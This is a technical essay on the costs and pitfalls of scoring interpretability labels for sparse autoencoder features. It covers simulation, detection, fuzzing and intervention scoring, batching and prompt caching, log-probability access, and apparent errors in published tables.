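Most of the savings, however, come from shorter prompts. On Llama, the written list costs about $151,000 more per million features than the all-at-once method, and $133,000 of that pays for input tokens. The instructions and worked examples take about 4,500 tokens in the written-list prompt and 875 in the all-at-once prompt. The written-list prompt is longer because it has to show the scorer how to copy a list, so each example appears once with blanks and once with values, in the bulky format described above.

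So part of the five-fold saving comes from the more compact format, which a researcher could use without log-probabilities. If a list prompt were as short as the all-at-once prompt, and the scorer used four output tokens for each token of the context, scoring would cost about 14 percent more than the all-at-once method on Llama and about 61 percent more on Sonnet. Scorers might not copy a compact list reliably, though. OpenAI moved from a tab-separated list to the bulkier format because models reproduced the bulkier one more faithfully.

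The time saved is probably larger than the money on Llama, because the scorer no longer has to write 467 tokens for every context.

### Does the shortcut give the same score?

The three procedures give the scorer different information. With placeholders, or with one prompt per token, the scorer rates each token from the text before it. With a written list, it has the whole context and its own earlier ratings, so it can use the fact that "tight" comes before "end" when it rates "tight".

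Seeing the later text can mislead the scorer, because the subject model works from left to right and its activation on "tight" can't depend on the next word. Suppose a feature fires on every "tight" that follows a team's name. A scorer that sees "schedule" after "tight" would predict 0 and be wrong, while a scorer without the later text might be right.

The procedures also fail in different ways. If the scorer makes a mistake while copying a list and returns the wrong number of entries, OpenAI's code replaces all the predictions for that context with zeros. A good label can then get a lower score because of a formatting error, and a weak scorer is likely to make more of these errors. The placeholder method avoids this problem, but it depends on how the scorer divides text into tokens. When a line break merges with the token that follows it, the code gives that token a prediction of 0. The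 formula also assumes that the scorer treats "10" as one token. If a model splits numbers into digits, the probability of a 10 would be counted under 1, so the strongest predictions would become some of the weakest.

Bills and colleagues ran scoring experiments with human contractors. Such experiments can show whether simulation scores agree with people's judgements of the labels, but not whether the one-pass shortcut gives the same scores as a separate prompt for each token. Testing that would require running both methods with the same scorer, labels and contexts.

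This matters for anyone comparing results from Delphi. Since version 0.1.1, released in August 2025, its default pipeline has used all-at-once simulation for models that run locally and the slower setting for models reached through an API. Two groups using the same library, labels and scorer can therefore get their scores from different procedures. Comparing the two procedures on 200 features, with 100 contexts each, would cost about $45 at the paper's Llama prices.

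### Who can get the log-probabilities?

Providers can return log-probabilities for the tokens a model writes, the tokens in the prompt, both, or neither. Simulation with one prompt per token needs only output log-probabilities, but all-at-once simulation needs prompt log-probabilities, which are much harder to get.

The restriction goes back almost to the start of automated labelling. The early scorer at Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels, ran on OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Neuronpedia described that model as expensive and suggested that contributors look for prompts that would work on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did not return log-probabilities. A later version of OpenAI's own code will not run the all-at-once method with chat-style prompts, because OpenAI's public service had stopped returning the log-probabilities that the method requires. The written list replaced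 it.

Closed providers were still withholding prompt log-probabilities when Paulo and colleagues priced all-at-once simulation on Sonnet, so that price is hypothetical.

Access seems to have changed little by mid-2026. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, has scorers that measure how well a model predicts a given text, and they need the same prompt log-probabilities. UK AISI's *Perplexity* lists two providers that work with these scorers, vLLM (open-source software for running models on one's own or rented hardware) and Amazon's SageMaker (only when the endpoint runs vLLM). The list includes no closed provider, but it covers what Inspect supports, so it is only indirect evidence of what each company's API returns.

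An open model doesn't solve the problem if someone else hosts it, since the host decides what its API returns. Paulo and colleagues say that a researcher without a local model would have to simulate token by token. The all-at-once prices for Llama are thus also somewhat hypothetical, because they apply API rates to a method that usually requires running the model oneself. They still roughly indicate the amount of computation, but the researcher would actually pay for GPU hours.

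As of late 2026, simulation on GPT-6 Luna, a closed model, costs about seven times as much as it would if the model returned log-probabilities. A researcher who wants simulation scores at the lower price has to use an open scorer, even if a closed one would apply the labels better.

### Graded answers in detection and fuzzing

Detection and fuzzing can use log-probabilities too, and here the output kind is enough. For each context, the probabilities of the answers 1 and 0 give a confidence

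$$c = \frac{p(1)}{p(0) + p(1)}$$

The scorer processes and generates the same tokens as before, so getting its confidence costs nothing extra if the provider returns output log-probabilities without a surcharge.

In the earlier detection prompt with the five football contexts, the feature fires on the snippets about Gronkowski and offensive linemen, but not on those about the defensive end, the months in Tolkien or advertising. Suppose the scorer's confidences are 0.98 and 0.70 for the two activating contexts, and 0.60, 0.01 and 0.02 for the others. As yes-or-no answers, these become 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The third answer is wrong, so balanced accuracy is 83 percent. The AUROC is still 1, because both activating contexts have higher confidences than all three of the others.

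The yes-or-no score combines two faults. The label may fail to separate the contexts, or it may separate them while the scorer sets the threshold between yes and no in the wrong place. Here the label ranks the contexts perfectly, but the scorer answers yes slightly too often. The difference matters when switching to a cheaper scorer, because the new model may answer yes more or less often for every label without being any worse at ranking contexts.

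If ties count as half, an AUROC computed from plain 1s and 0s equals balanced accuracy, which is 83 percent in this example, so it adds no information. Graded confidences make AUROC a separate measurement and put detection and fuzzing on the same scale as embedding and surprisal scoring. A researcher could then see which method better separates the same contexts, which they can't tell by comparing one method's accuracy with another's AUROC.

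Reading log-probabilities has some limits. The scorer writes its five digits in order, so its confidence for the third context depends partly on its answers for the first two. A model that reasons before it answers may reach its decision before it writes the digits, and the probabilities may then be close to 0 or 1 even when the choice was hard. AUROC also doesn't measure how well any particular threshold works, which is a drawback for someone who wants to use the label as a yes-or-no test for a concept, so it makes sense to report balanced accuracy as well.

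It is still unclear whether the graded version gives better scores in practice. Paulo and colleagues suggest that token probabilities could improve both detection and fuzzing, but they report no measured gain. Delphi has a setting to collect them, which is off by default. An experiment could score the same labels with and without token probabilities on 10, 20 and 50 contexts, and check which version comes closer to the result on several hundred. If graded answers reached the same precision with half the contexts, they would halve the cost of detection.

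## How much do batching and prompt caching save?

Scoring prompts for a given method all start with the same instructions and worked examples, whichever feature they test. Batching puts several contexts in one prompt, so that they share this opening. Prompt caching stores the computation for the opening and reuses it in later prompts, usually at a lower price. For fuzzing, batches of five use about a quarter of the input tokens that single contexts would, and caching can cut the remaining input cost by roughly two thirds.

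### Tokens per context

Suppose the fixed opening has $P$ tokens, each context adds $e$ tokens, and a prompt holds $b$ contexts. The input tokens per context are then

$$T(b) = \frac{P}{b} + e$$

Of the 19,600 input tokens that Paulo and colleagues count for fuzzing a feature on 100 contexts, 14,200 belong to the openings of the 20 prompts. So $P$ is 14,200 / 20 = 710 and $e$ is 5,400 / 100 = 54. Their detection figures give 595 and 51. The formula then predicts the cost at other batch sizes:

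| Contexts per prompt | Fuzzing, tokens per context | Detection, tokens per context | Fuzzing a million features at $0.10 per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 764 | 646 | $7,640 |
| 5 | 196 | 170 | $1,960 |
| 20 | 90 | 81 | $900 |
| 100 | 61 | 57 | $610 |

The last column assumes 100 contexts per feature and excludes output tokens, which add about $125 at $0.50 per million. Increasing the batch size from one context to five saves 568 tokens per context, while increasing it from five to 100 saves only another 135. No batch size can bring the total below 54 tokens per context.

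The formula is slightly off at the extremes because it counts the label's tokens in $e$, even though the label appears only once per prompt. For a 30-token label, the true figure would be about 24 tokens higher at one context per prompt and 6 lower at 100.

In 2024, EleutherAI measured nearly the same values, 725 tokens for the opening and 53 for the part that changes. The 53 tokens probably cover one context, not five as its post says, because five contexts of 32 tokens would take 160. If so, a full prompt had about 990 tokens instead of 778, and the post's price of $125 per million features for a five-context score on GPT-4o mini should have been about $156.

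### How much of fuzzing's advantage is batching?

The 5-fold gap that Paulo and colleagues report between fuzzing and all-at-once simulation comes mostly from batching. Their simulation prompts hold one context each and take 1,049 tokens, while their fuzzing prompts hold five and take 196 tokens per context, a ratio of 5.4. A fuzzing prompt with one context would take 764 tokens, so the ratio at equal batch size would be only 1.4. Batching five contexts per fuzzing prompt accounts for the remaining factor of 3.9. Paulo and colleagues did not measure this split, which is calculated here from their token counts.

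Simulation could also use batches. Its prompt has an 875-token opening, and each context adds 174 tokens. With five contexts per prompt, simulation would use 349 tokens per context, a third of the published figure and 1.8 times as many as fuzzing. With very large batches, the ratio of simulation tokens to fuzzing tokens would approach 174 / 54, or 3.2. Fuzzing's compact format does save tokens, but the saving is small when both methods repeat the full opening for every context.

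Batching might be safer for all-at-once simulation than for fuzzing. The scorer writes no answers, so it can't carry a mistake from one answer into the next, although earlier text could still affect its predictions. The worked examples already show two snippets under each label, but whether the scores would hold up with five or ten is untested.

### Prompt caching

A language model processes text from left to right, so two prompts that begin with the same 710 tokens produce the same intermediate results for those tokens. The provider can store these results after the first prompt and reuse them. The match has to start at the first token, so the label should come after the worked examples, as it does in Paulo and colleagues' prompts. Every feature in a dictionary can then share the same stored opening.

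Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the standard price of reading stored tokens as a tenth of the input price, with a twentieth for Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.1. For Claude models on Google's platform, Google Cloud's *prompt caching* lists a 25 percent surcharge for storing tokens and a lifetime of five minutes, renewed at each use. A single reuse recovers the surcharge, since writing the opening of a prompt once and reading it once costs 1.35 times its normal price, compared with 2 times for sending it twice without caching. The surcharge is negligible in a run of millions of prompts.

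If reused tokens cost a tenth, the input for 100 contexts costs as much as the following numbers of full-price tokens:

| Method | Input tokens | Reusable | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 (70%) | 6,290 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 (72%) | 6,820 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 (83%) | 26,150 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 (91%) | 91,000 |

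Caching saves proportionally more on all-at-once simulation than on fuzzing, so the cost ratio between them falls from 5.4 to 3.8. For token-by-token simulation, caching lowers the ratio from 27 to 19 if output and input tokens cost the same, but raises it from 35 to 40 if output tokens cost five times as much, because caching gives no discount on output.

Caching also reduces the benefit of larger batches. The cached opening is billed at a tenth of the full price, so it costs as much as 71 full-price tokens. Fuzzing then costs the equivalent of 125 full-price tokens per context with one context per prompt, and 68 with five. Scoring contexts one at a time with caching is therefore cheaper than scoring them five at a time without it, and scoring five at a time with caching costs the same as scoring 50 at a time without it. Caching doesn't change the text the scorer receives, so it should not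 change the scorer's answers.

Providers only cache openings above a minimum length. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, from 2025, lists minimums starting at 1,024 tokens, which rules out the openings for detection (595), fuzzing (710) and all-at-once simulation (875). Only the opening for token-by-token simulation, at about 4,500 tokens, is long enough. According to a 2026 tutorial by Noqta, the minimum is 512 tokens for Claude Opus 5 but 4,096 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and shorter prompts go uncached without an error message. A researcher who budgets for cached prices should therefore check the first few bills, especially with a small, cheap scorer.

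A longer prompt can be cheaper if the added length makes it eligible for caching. Extending the fuzzing opening from 710 tokens to 1,024 with more worked examples would meet the lower 2025 minimum. A five-context prompt would then cost as much as 372 full-price tokens, compared with 980 for the original without caching. Even padding the opening to 4,096 tokens would reduce the cost to 680. The extra examples could change the scorer's answers, though, so the new prompt would need to be checked against the old one.

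### Delayed jobs and local hardware

Providers also use "batch" for their discounted delayed jobs. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (Hilbig, 2026) distinguishes the two meanings. In a delayed job, each item still has its own prompt, and only the queueing and billing change. Hilbig sent 7,605 classification requests to GPT-5.5 this way and had no parsing or API errors. The discounts at Groq and OpenAI therefore lower the bill without the risks of putting more contexts in a prompt.

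The batching and caching discounts may combine. According to Claude API Cookbook's *Claude Prompt Caching, Explained*, an unofficial guide, Anthropic's 50 percent discount for delayed jobs also applies to cached tokens, which then cost 5 percent of the normal input price. Input for fuzzing would fall from 19,600 full-price tokens per feature to the equivalent of 3,410, a saving of 83 percent. A delayed job might leave more than five minutes between prompts, and the stored opening would then expire. Anthropic offers a one-hour lifetime for twice the normal input price, which saves money from the second reuse.

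On a researcher's own GPUs, software such as vLLM can keep the prompt's opening in memory, a technique called prefix caching. The model then skips most of the work for those tokens, and there is no fee for reading them. Excluding the repeated tokens, fuzzing needs 5,400 tokens per feature and all-at-once simulation needs 17,400, or 3.2 times as many. Fuzzing needs about 54 new tokens per context at any batch size, so larger batches would save little prompt processing.

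In Hilbig's timings on a laptop, putting ten items in each prompt made five local models only 1.2 to 1.9 times faster per item. Batching should help most when instructions are long, because the items share one copy of them. But the median speedup was 1.20 for tasks with long instructions and 1.34 for those with short ones, possibly because the software was already reusing the instructions between prompts.

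On local hardware, the bottleneck may also be something that token counts don't measure. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an all-at-once simulation run with Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia H200. The run took over two hours for 11,590 sequences, and the GPU was only 4.6 percent busy on average, because the software was processing the 100 most likely tokens at every prompt position on the CPU. Reading only the eleven values the method needs would avoid the delay.

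### Lists that the software can't read

In detection and fuzzing, the software matches each digit in the scorer's answer to a context by its position in the list. If a scorer returns 19 digits for 20 contexts, there is no way to tell which one is missing. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used up to eight contexts per prompt and discarded the whole batch when the list was too short or unreadable. With 100 contexts per prompt, one such failure could leave a feature with no score.

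The rate of unreadable answers depends heavily on the scorer. Chen ran the same fuzzing prompts, with five contexts each, on two open models. Llama 3.1 70B gave an unreadable answer in 16 of 8,102 calls. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, did so in 2,017, or 25 percent. Most of those were malformed lists with stray text or doubled commas, 210 had only a trailing comma, and 91 had the wrong number of digits. With Gemma, Chen could therefore compare two versions of the test on only 386 of 500 features. A more lenient parser would recover some of these answers, but not those with the wrong number of digits.

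Larger batches can make the problem much worse on some tasks. In Hilbig's tests with ten items per prompt, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable output for 72 percent of the items in one task, and GPT-5.5 did so for 68 percent in another. With one item per prompt, only 0.06 percent of all outputs were unusable. Asking the scorer to give each context's number along with its answer is safer, though it adds a few output tokens.

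### Answers that depend on the batch

A scorer can also return a correctly formatted list whose answers depend on one another, or on which other contexts were in the prompt. Cheng, Kasai and Yu, who introduced the technique in *Batch Prompting* (2023), found that accuracy on questions about tables fell as they put more questions in a prompt. They suspected that wrong answers early in a batch could lead to later errors.

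The scorer may also guess how many answers should be 1. When a test has 100 activating and 100 non-activating contexts, the share of activating contexts varies widely between random batches of five, and about 6 percent of these batches are all of one kind. A random batch of 100 will almost always have between 40 and 60 activating contexts. A scorer that assumes an even split could then mark the half that fits the label best, even if the label is too vague to judge any context alone. The fuzzing prompt includes a warning that all, none or some of the examples may be correct, but the detection prompt does not.

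Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, found a pattern consistent with this kind of guessing. They had Llama 3.3 70B decide which studies belonged in five literature reviews, first one at a time and then in batches of 20. Between 5.6 and 26.7 percent of the decisions changed. In the four reviews where fewer than a fifth of the studies belonged, batching raised the share of yes answers by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53 percent belonged, it lowered the share by 25.3 points. Telling the model the true percentage made no difference to its batched decisions. The result suggests that batching could also skew feature tests that use equal numbers of positive and negative examples, though only one review was near an even split and study abstracts are much longer than 32-token contexts.

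Large batches pose a further risk in fuzzing because they make it easier for the scorer to spot how the test was built. In the fuzzing tests that Chen examined on Neuronpedia, non-activating contexts usually had more marked tokens than activating ones. A rule that compared the number of marks across a feature's 25 contexts, without reading the label, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.905 on GPT-2 features, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers. A prompt with five contexts shows only part of that pattern, and Llama's score hardly changed when Chen removed it, but a prompt with all 25 would show the whole pattern.

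### Accuracy at different batch sizes

No one seems to have directly measured feature scores at different batch sizes. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested how scores change with the text corpus, the random choice of contexts, the explainer and the wording of the label. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. But the study did not vary batch size or include it in its checklist of details that papers should report.

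The best evidence comes from ordinary text classification. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on classifying 3,962 tweets in batches of 1 to 1,000. Six models stayed within 2 percentage points of their single-tweet accuracy up to batches of 100, while token costs fell by more than 80 percent. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, and nano's accuracy began to fall at batches of five. The yes-or-no task, which most resembles detection, was the most sensitive to batch size in relative terms, and most models lost 5 to 9 points on it by batches of 1,000.

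Small batches can improve accuracy. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash and found that some larger batch size was more accurate than one text per prompt in more than half of the configurations, although performance dropped markedly at 1,000 texts per prompt. Hilbig found that moving local models from one item per prompt to ten changed F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by an average of between −0.023 and +0.010.

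The number of items in a prompt seems to affect accuracy more than the prompt's length does. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. Success declined slowly up to about 100 items and then collapsed. In a further test on some of the models, adding irrelevant text that more than doubled the length of each item made little difference. Totalling is a harsher test than detection, since one wrong item can make the total wrong, but the results suggest that 20 long contexts may be safer than 100 short ones.

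Batching has an extra benefit for scorers that reason before answering, because a larger batch spreads the thinking tokens over more contexts. If a model writes 200 thinking tokens per prompt at five times the input price, those tokens cost more than the opening of the fuzzing prompt. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 with up to 15 questions per prompt, and batching reduced the number of reasoning tokens on all 13 datasets.

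A 2-point change may be acceptable for sorting good labels from bad ones, but it matters when comparing dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000, a difference of only 3 points. Scores for such comparisons should therefore be computed with the same batch size.

With a cached opening, going from five contexts per prompt to 20 lowers the input cost of fuzzing by only about 16 percent, a small saving for the added risk. Without caching, the same change saves 54 percent, which is enough to justify a test. Fuzzing 200 features on 100 contexts each, at all four batch sizes in the first table, would cost less than $3 on GPT-6 Luna.

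## What does intervention scoring cost?

Paulo and colleagues' cost table leaves out intervention scoring, so any price for it is an estimate. Based on the count below, it would cost about $1,840 per million features for a 9-billion-parameter subject model, close to the price of detection on Llama 70B in late 2026. For a 405-billion-parameter subject model, it would cost about $54,000, while the price of detection would hardly change.

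### From prompts to a score

For each feature, Paulo and colleagues draw forty 64-token passages in which the feature fires. They rank the available passages by how strongly the feature fires and take eight from each fifth of the ranking. Ten go to the explainer, which writes a label for the feature's effects, and the other 30 are for scoring.

They cut each stretch off at the first token where the feature fires, so the feature is inactive in the text before that point. The subject model then continues each of the 30 scoring prompts twice, by up to eight tokens each time. One continuation runs without intervention, and for the other, the software adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at the last prompt token and every token after it.

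The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no training in following instructions. Paulo and colleagues chose a base model because its probabilities are better calibrated, meaning they more closely match how often something is true. The prompt starts with four worked examples, such as a sentence about the Great Wall of China with the label "Asia". The text to judge and the feature's label come next. The software then adds up the log-probabilities of the label's tokens. Because the label is part of the prompt, this step needs prompt log-probabilities, as all-at-once simulation does.

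The score $S$ is the rise in the label's log-probability from the clean text to the amplified text, averaged over the 30 prompts. If amplification makes the label 20 times more likely on ten prompts and has no effect on the other 20, the score is 10 × log(20) / 30, or 1.0.

### Setting the strength

The same multiple can barely affect one feature's output while turning another's into gibberish. To compare features at equal strength, Paulo and colleagues define strength by its effect on the subject model's predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the clean model gives the next token $v$ a probability of $p(v)$ and the amplified model gives it $q(v)$, the divergence is

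$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the clean model gives football words a total probability of 10 percent, and amplification raises this to 50 percent while reducing the probability of all other words proportionally. The divergence is then 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5), or 0.37.

A binary search finds the multiple that gives the target average divergence over the 30 prompts. The software tries the middle of a range, drops the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats until the average divergence is within 10 percent of the target. Each try requires another pass through the subject model for all 30 prompts.

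Paulo and colleagues don't report how many tries this took, but ten is a reasonable assumption. For small changes, the divergence grows roughly as the square of the multiple, so the multiple has to be within about 5 percent of the right value. Ten tries are enough to get that close if the search starts with a range up to 50 times the right value.

### Tokens and dollars

The estimate assumes that every prompt has the full 64 tokens, that every continuation has the full eight, and that the scorer's input includes both. That input is then about 250 tokens long: 150 for the worked examples, 72 for the prompt and continuation, and the rest for the label and the words around it.

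| Step | Model | Calculation | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and amplified continuations | Subject | 60 × 72 | 4,320 |
| Binary search | Subject | 10 × 30 × 64 | 19,200 |
| Judgments | Scorer | 60 × 250 | 15,000 |

The search accounts for 82 percent of the subject model's 23,520 tokens. The true count is lower because Paulo and colleagues cut the prompts short. If the feature first fires halfway through a prompt on average, the subject model processes about 12,000 tokens.

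A model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assumes a price of $1 an hour for an Nvidia A100 when costing its own tests. At that price, if an A100 manages 100 trillion useful operations a second, about a third of its peak, scoring one feature of a 9-billion-parameter model takes 6.6 seconds and costs 0.18 cents, or about $1,800 per million features. As a rough check, the same number of tokens would cost about $1,930 per million features at Groq's input price for Llama 3.1 8B, although an ordinary text API doesn't let customers amplify a feature.

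Much of this work is avoidable. The amplification starts at the last prompt token, so the results for all earlier tokens are the same in every try of the search and in both continuations. Software that stores them needs only about 2,700 subject-model tokens per feature, and the scorer can reuse its worked examples in the same way. The costs per million features are then:

| Subject model | Every prompt processed in full | Repeated text stored and reused |
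|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | $1,840 | $400 |
| 70 billion parameters | $9,810 | $1,320 |
| 405 billion parameters | $53,600 | $6,340 |

Actual costs are likely to be higher, especially in the second column. GPUs are inefficient when they process only a few tokens at a time, and a 405-billion-parameter model has to be split across many of them. Paulo and colleagues also tested several target strengths. If nothing is reused, each additional target adds about $1,400 per million features on the 9-billion-parameter model, because it needs its own search, amplified continuations and judgments.

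### Why the subject model matters so much

Detection and fuzzing also require the subject model, but only for one run over the text corpus, which records every feature's activations at once. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, which is 76 tokens per feature for a dictionary of 131,072 features. Under the same assumptions, that run costs about 50 cents for the whole dictionary on a 9-billion-parameter model and $22.50 on a 405-billion-parameter one.

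Intervention scoring needs separate runs for each feature, because amplifying one feature gives no information about the effect of amplifying another. Scoring the same dictionary would cost about $240 on the smaller model and $7,000 on the larger one.

A cheaper scorer does little to reduce the cost of intervention scoring, because the subject model accounts for 64 percent of the computation at 9 billion parameters and 99 percent at 405 billion. But a cheaper scorer does reduce the cost of detection scoring, which Chen puts at $580 per million features with Jev, a scorer that bills only for input tokens.

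Intervention scoring also requires changing the subject model's activations while it generates text, so an outsider needs the weights or the developer's help. But anyone with a file of recorded contexts can run detection, even if the model is private.

### What later output tests cost

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) use a multiple-choice test. The subject model continues three short openings, such as "I think", by up to 25 tokens at each of four intervention strengths. This produces 12 texts for the target feature and 12 for each of two random features. GPT-4o mini then reads the label and all 36 texts and picks the set that fits the label. The test doesn't use the judge's log-probabilities, so almost any API will do. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same design.

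The judge's prompt is probably about 1,750 tokens long, which would cost less than $300 per million features at GPT-4o mini's prices. But each feature is scored only as right or wrong, and a random guess is right a third of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy and average it over thousands of features. The test is better suited to comparing labelling methods than to finding individual bad labels.

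The paper gives compute figures only for writing labels, and one of them looks far too low. TokenChange, one of its labelling methods, runs 32 prompts of 32 tokens with the feature amplified and lists the tokens whose scores change most. The paper estimates that labelling every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B this way takes 9.9 × 10¹³ operations, about 400 times less than labelling from activating text. By the paper's own formula, that is enough to process only about 8,000 tokens. The model has 239,616 MLP neurons, and running 1,024 tokens for each would take about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 75 times more than labelling from activating text. The published figure seems to leave out repeating the run for every neuron.

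Puri and colleagues have the subject model continue 50 sentences by 30 tokens at each of seven settings, including one with the feature switched off. This requires generating up to 10,500 tokens per feature, compared with 480 in Paulo and colleagues' protocol. A judge rates whether each text expresses the label. If $R_0$ is the share of texts that express the label with the feature off, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, the score is $(R_{\max}-R_0)/(1-R_0)$, with a minimum of zero. A rise from 10 to 28 percent therefore scores 0.2.

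They estimate 2.4 cents of GPU time per feature, plus 0.42 cents for GPT-4o mini, or about $28,000 per million features. The GPU figure corresponds to 86 seconds on an A100, although their text says one minute. It also covers three other tests, and they describe their setup as suboptimal. Still, the GPU time alone costs $24,000 per million features, 13 times the $1,840 estimate, and the subject models have only 2 and 8 billion parameters. An inefficient setup can therefore outweigh any saving in tokens.

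Longer texts and repeated attempts raise the cost further. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested features on ten instructions at six strengths, with up to 128 tokens per answer. They paid about $5 in judge fees per 100 features, which would be $50,000 per million at that rate. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, used an agent that repeatedly tests and rewrites a feature's labels. It used 758,000 tokens per feature, compared with 4,840 for TokenChange, and raised the average score of the output labels from 27.8 to 66.7 percent. Even at $0.10 per million tokens, the agent would cost about $76,000 per million features.

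### What does the money buy?

Intervention scoring can identify a clear role for features that fail the cheaper tests. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores. One feature that promotes words about reputation scored only 0.6 on detection. It fires where such a word is likely to come next. Its effect on the output is far easier to describe than those contexts, because a label for them would have to capture much of what the model uses to predict the word.

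The fuzzing scores were for labels written from contexts, and the intervention scores were for labels written from effects, so the correlation doesn't mean that labels with high fuzzing scores fail under intervention. There was little correlation in early layers, where nearly all intervention scores were low, or in layer 41, for unclear reasons.

The best-known study of the same labels is *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues. They first checked 300 neuron labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. The neurons fired in 64 percent of the cases where their labels implied they would, and the labels covered only half of the cases in which the neurons fired. Even among these top labels, those with higher simulation scores were no more accurate.

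Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ranked neurons by the scores of their labels for a concept, such as numbers or locations, and swapped the values of the top-ranked ones. On most tasks, this worked about as well as swapping the values of randomly chosen neurons.

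The swaps worked much better when the researchers instead chose neurons by their activations, taking those that fired on the concept but not elsewhere. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the effect. So the study is stronger evidence against those labels and their scores than against context data in general. It also concerns single neurons in an old model, and none of them changed the model's behaviour on its own.

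SAE features show a milder version of the problem. In the multiple-choice test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, the judge picked the right texts for 49 percent of labels written from activating text and 57 percent of labels written from the tokens a feature promotes. These figures are for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features with good labels for both contexts and effects, and the two labels differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of them. One feature fires on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, so its context label gives a fair idea of its effect. Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", which its context label would not suggest.

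Context scores also only weakly predict which SAEs are useful for steering, which means using features to control a model's output. Wang and colleagues compared 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.30, so the SAE with the better context score was also better for steering in roughly 65 percent of pairs. When they kept only the features with the strongest effect on the model's predictions, the correlation disappeared.

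These results count against saving money the way Puri and colleagues do, by running their output test only on features that score at least 0.5 on two of their context tests. This filter avoids a lot of text generation, but it also excludes features like the reputation one if their context labels score badly, and an output test can add the most for those features.

Reading a feature's direct effect from the model's weights is a cheaper first step. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, which gives the tokens it promotes without running any text. For all 131,072 features of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary, this takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, around a third of the number the $1,840 estimate allows for a single feature. Liu and Deng checked samples of features with coherent token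 lists by switching them off. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than switching off a comparable feature without a coherent list. However, only about a quarter of the Gemma 2 features had coherent lists by their criteria, and the method doesn't test whether a written label is right.

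## Can a small open model do the scoring?

At late-2026 prices, detection on Llama 3.1 8B costs half as much as on Llama 3.1 70B and less than a hundredth as much as on GPT-6.2 Astra. The small model gives lower scores on average, which a researcher can correct for. It is less clear whether the small model ranks labels in the same order as a large one, and the best-known comparison of scorers appears to contain an error in the figures that matter most.

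### Three scorers, same labels

Paulo and colleagues gave the same labels to three scorers. The table shows the median score, with the range of the middle half of the features in brackets:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.70 (0.60–0.81) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.76 (0.66–0.88) |
| Detection | 0.70 (0.59–0.81) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.72 (0.58–0.87) |
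| Simulation | 0.26 (0.25–0.31) | 0.29 (0.28–0.32) | 0.33 (0.29–0.36) |

Random labels score about 0.51 on fuzzing and detection with the usual 70B scorer. If they score the same with the 8B model, its margin over random labels is about three quarters of the 70B model's on fuzzing, and a slightly larger fraction on detection.

A higher median doesn't make a model a better scorer. Sonnet's median detection score is lower than Llama 70B's, but its scores are more spread out, with a middle range of 29 points compared with 22. A scorer that applies labels strictly should give good labels higher scores and bad labels lower ones, which may not change the median much.

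### The duplicated figures

The ICML 2025 version of the paper also has a table that compares explainers instead of scorers. The Llama 70B figures should match across the two tables, because that model wrote and scored the labels in both cases. The Llama 8B figures should differ, because the 8B model wrote the labels in the explainer table but scored the 70B model's labels in the scorer table. However, the 8B fuzzing and detection entries are identical, including both ends of each range. The 8B simulation medians are also the same, at 0.26, but their ranges differ (0.23–0.30 for the explainer and 0.25–0.31 for the scorer).

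Six matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper's text on scorers has the same heading as its text on explainers and calls the scorers "the explainer model", so someone may have adapted one part from the other and left old entries in the table.

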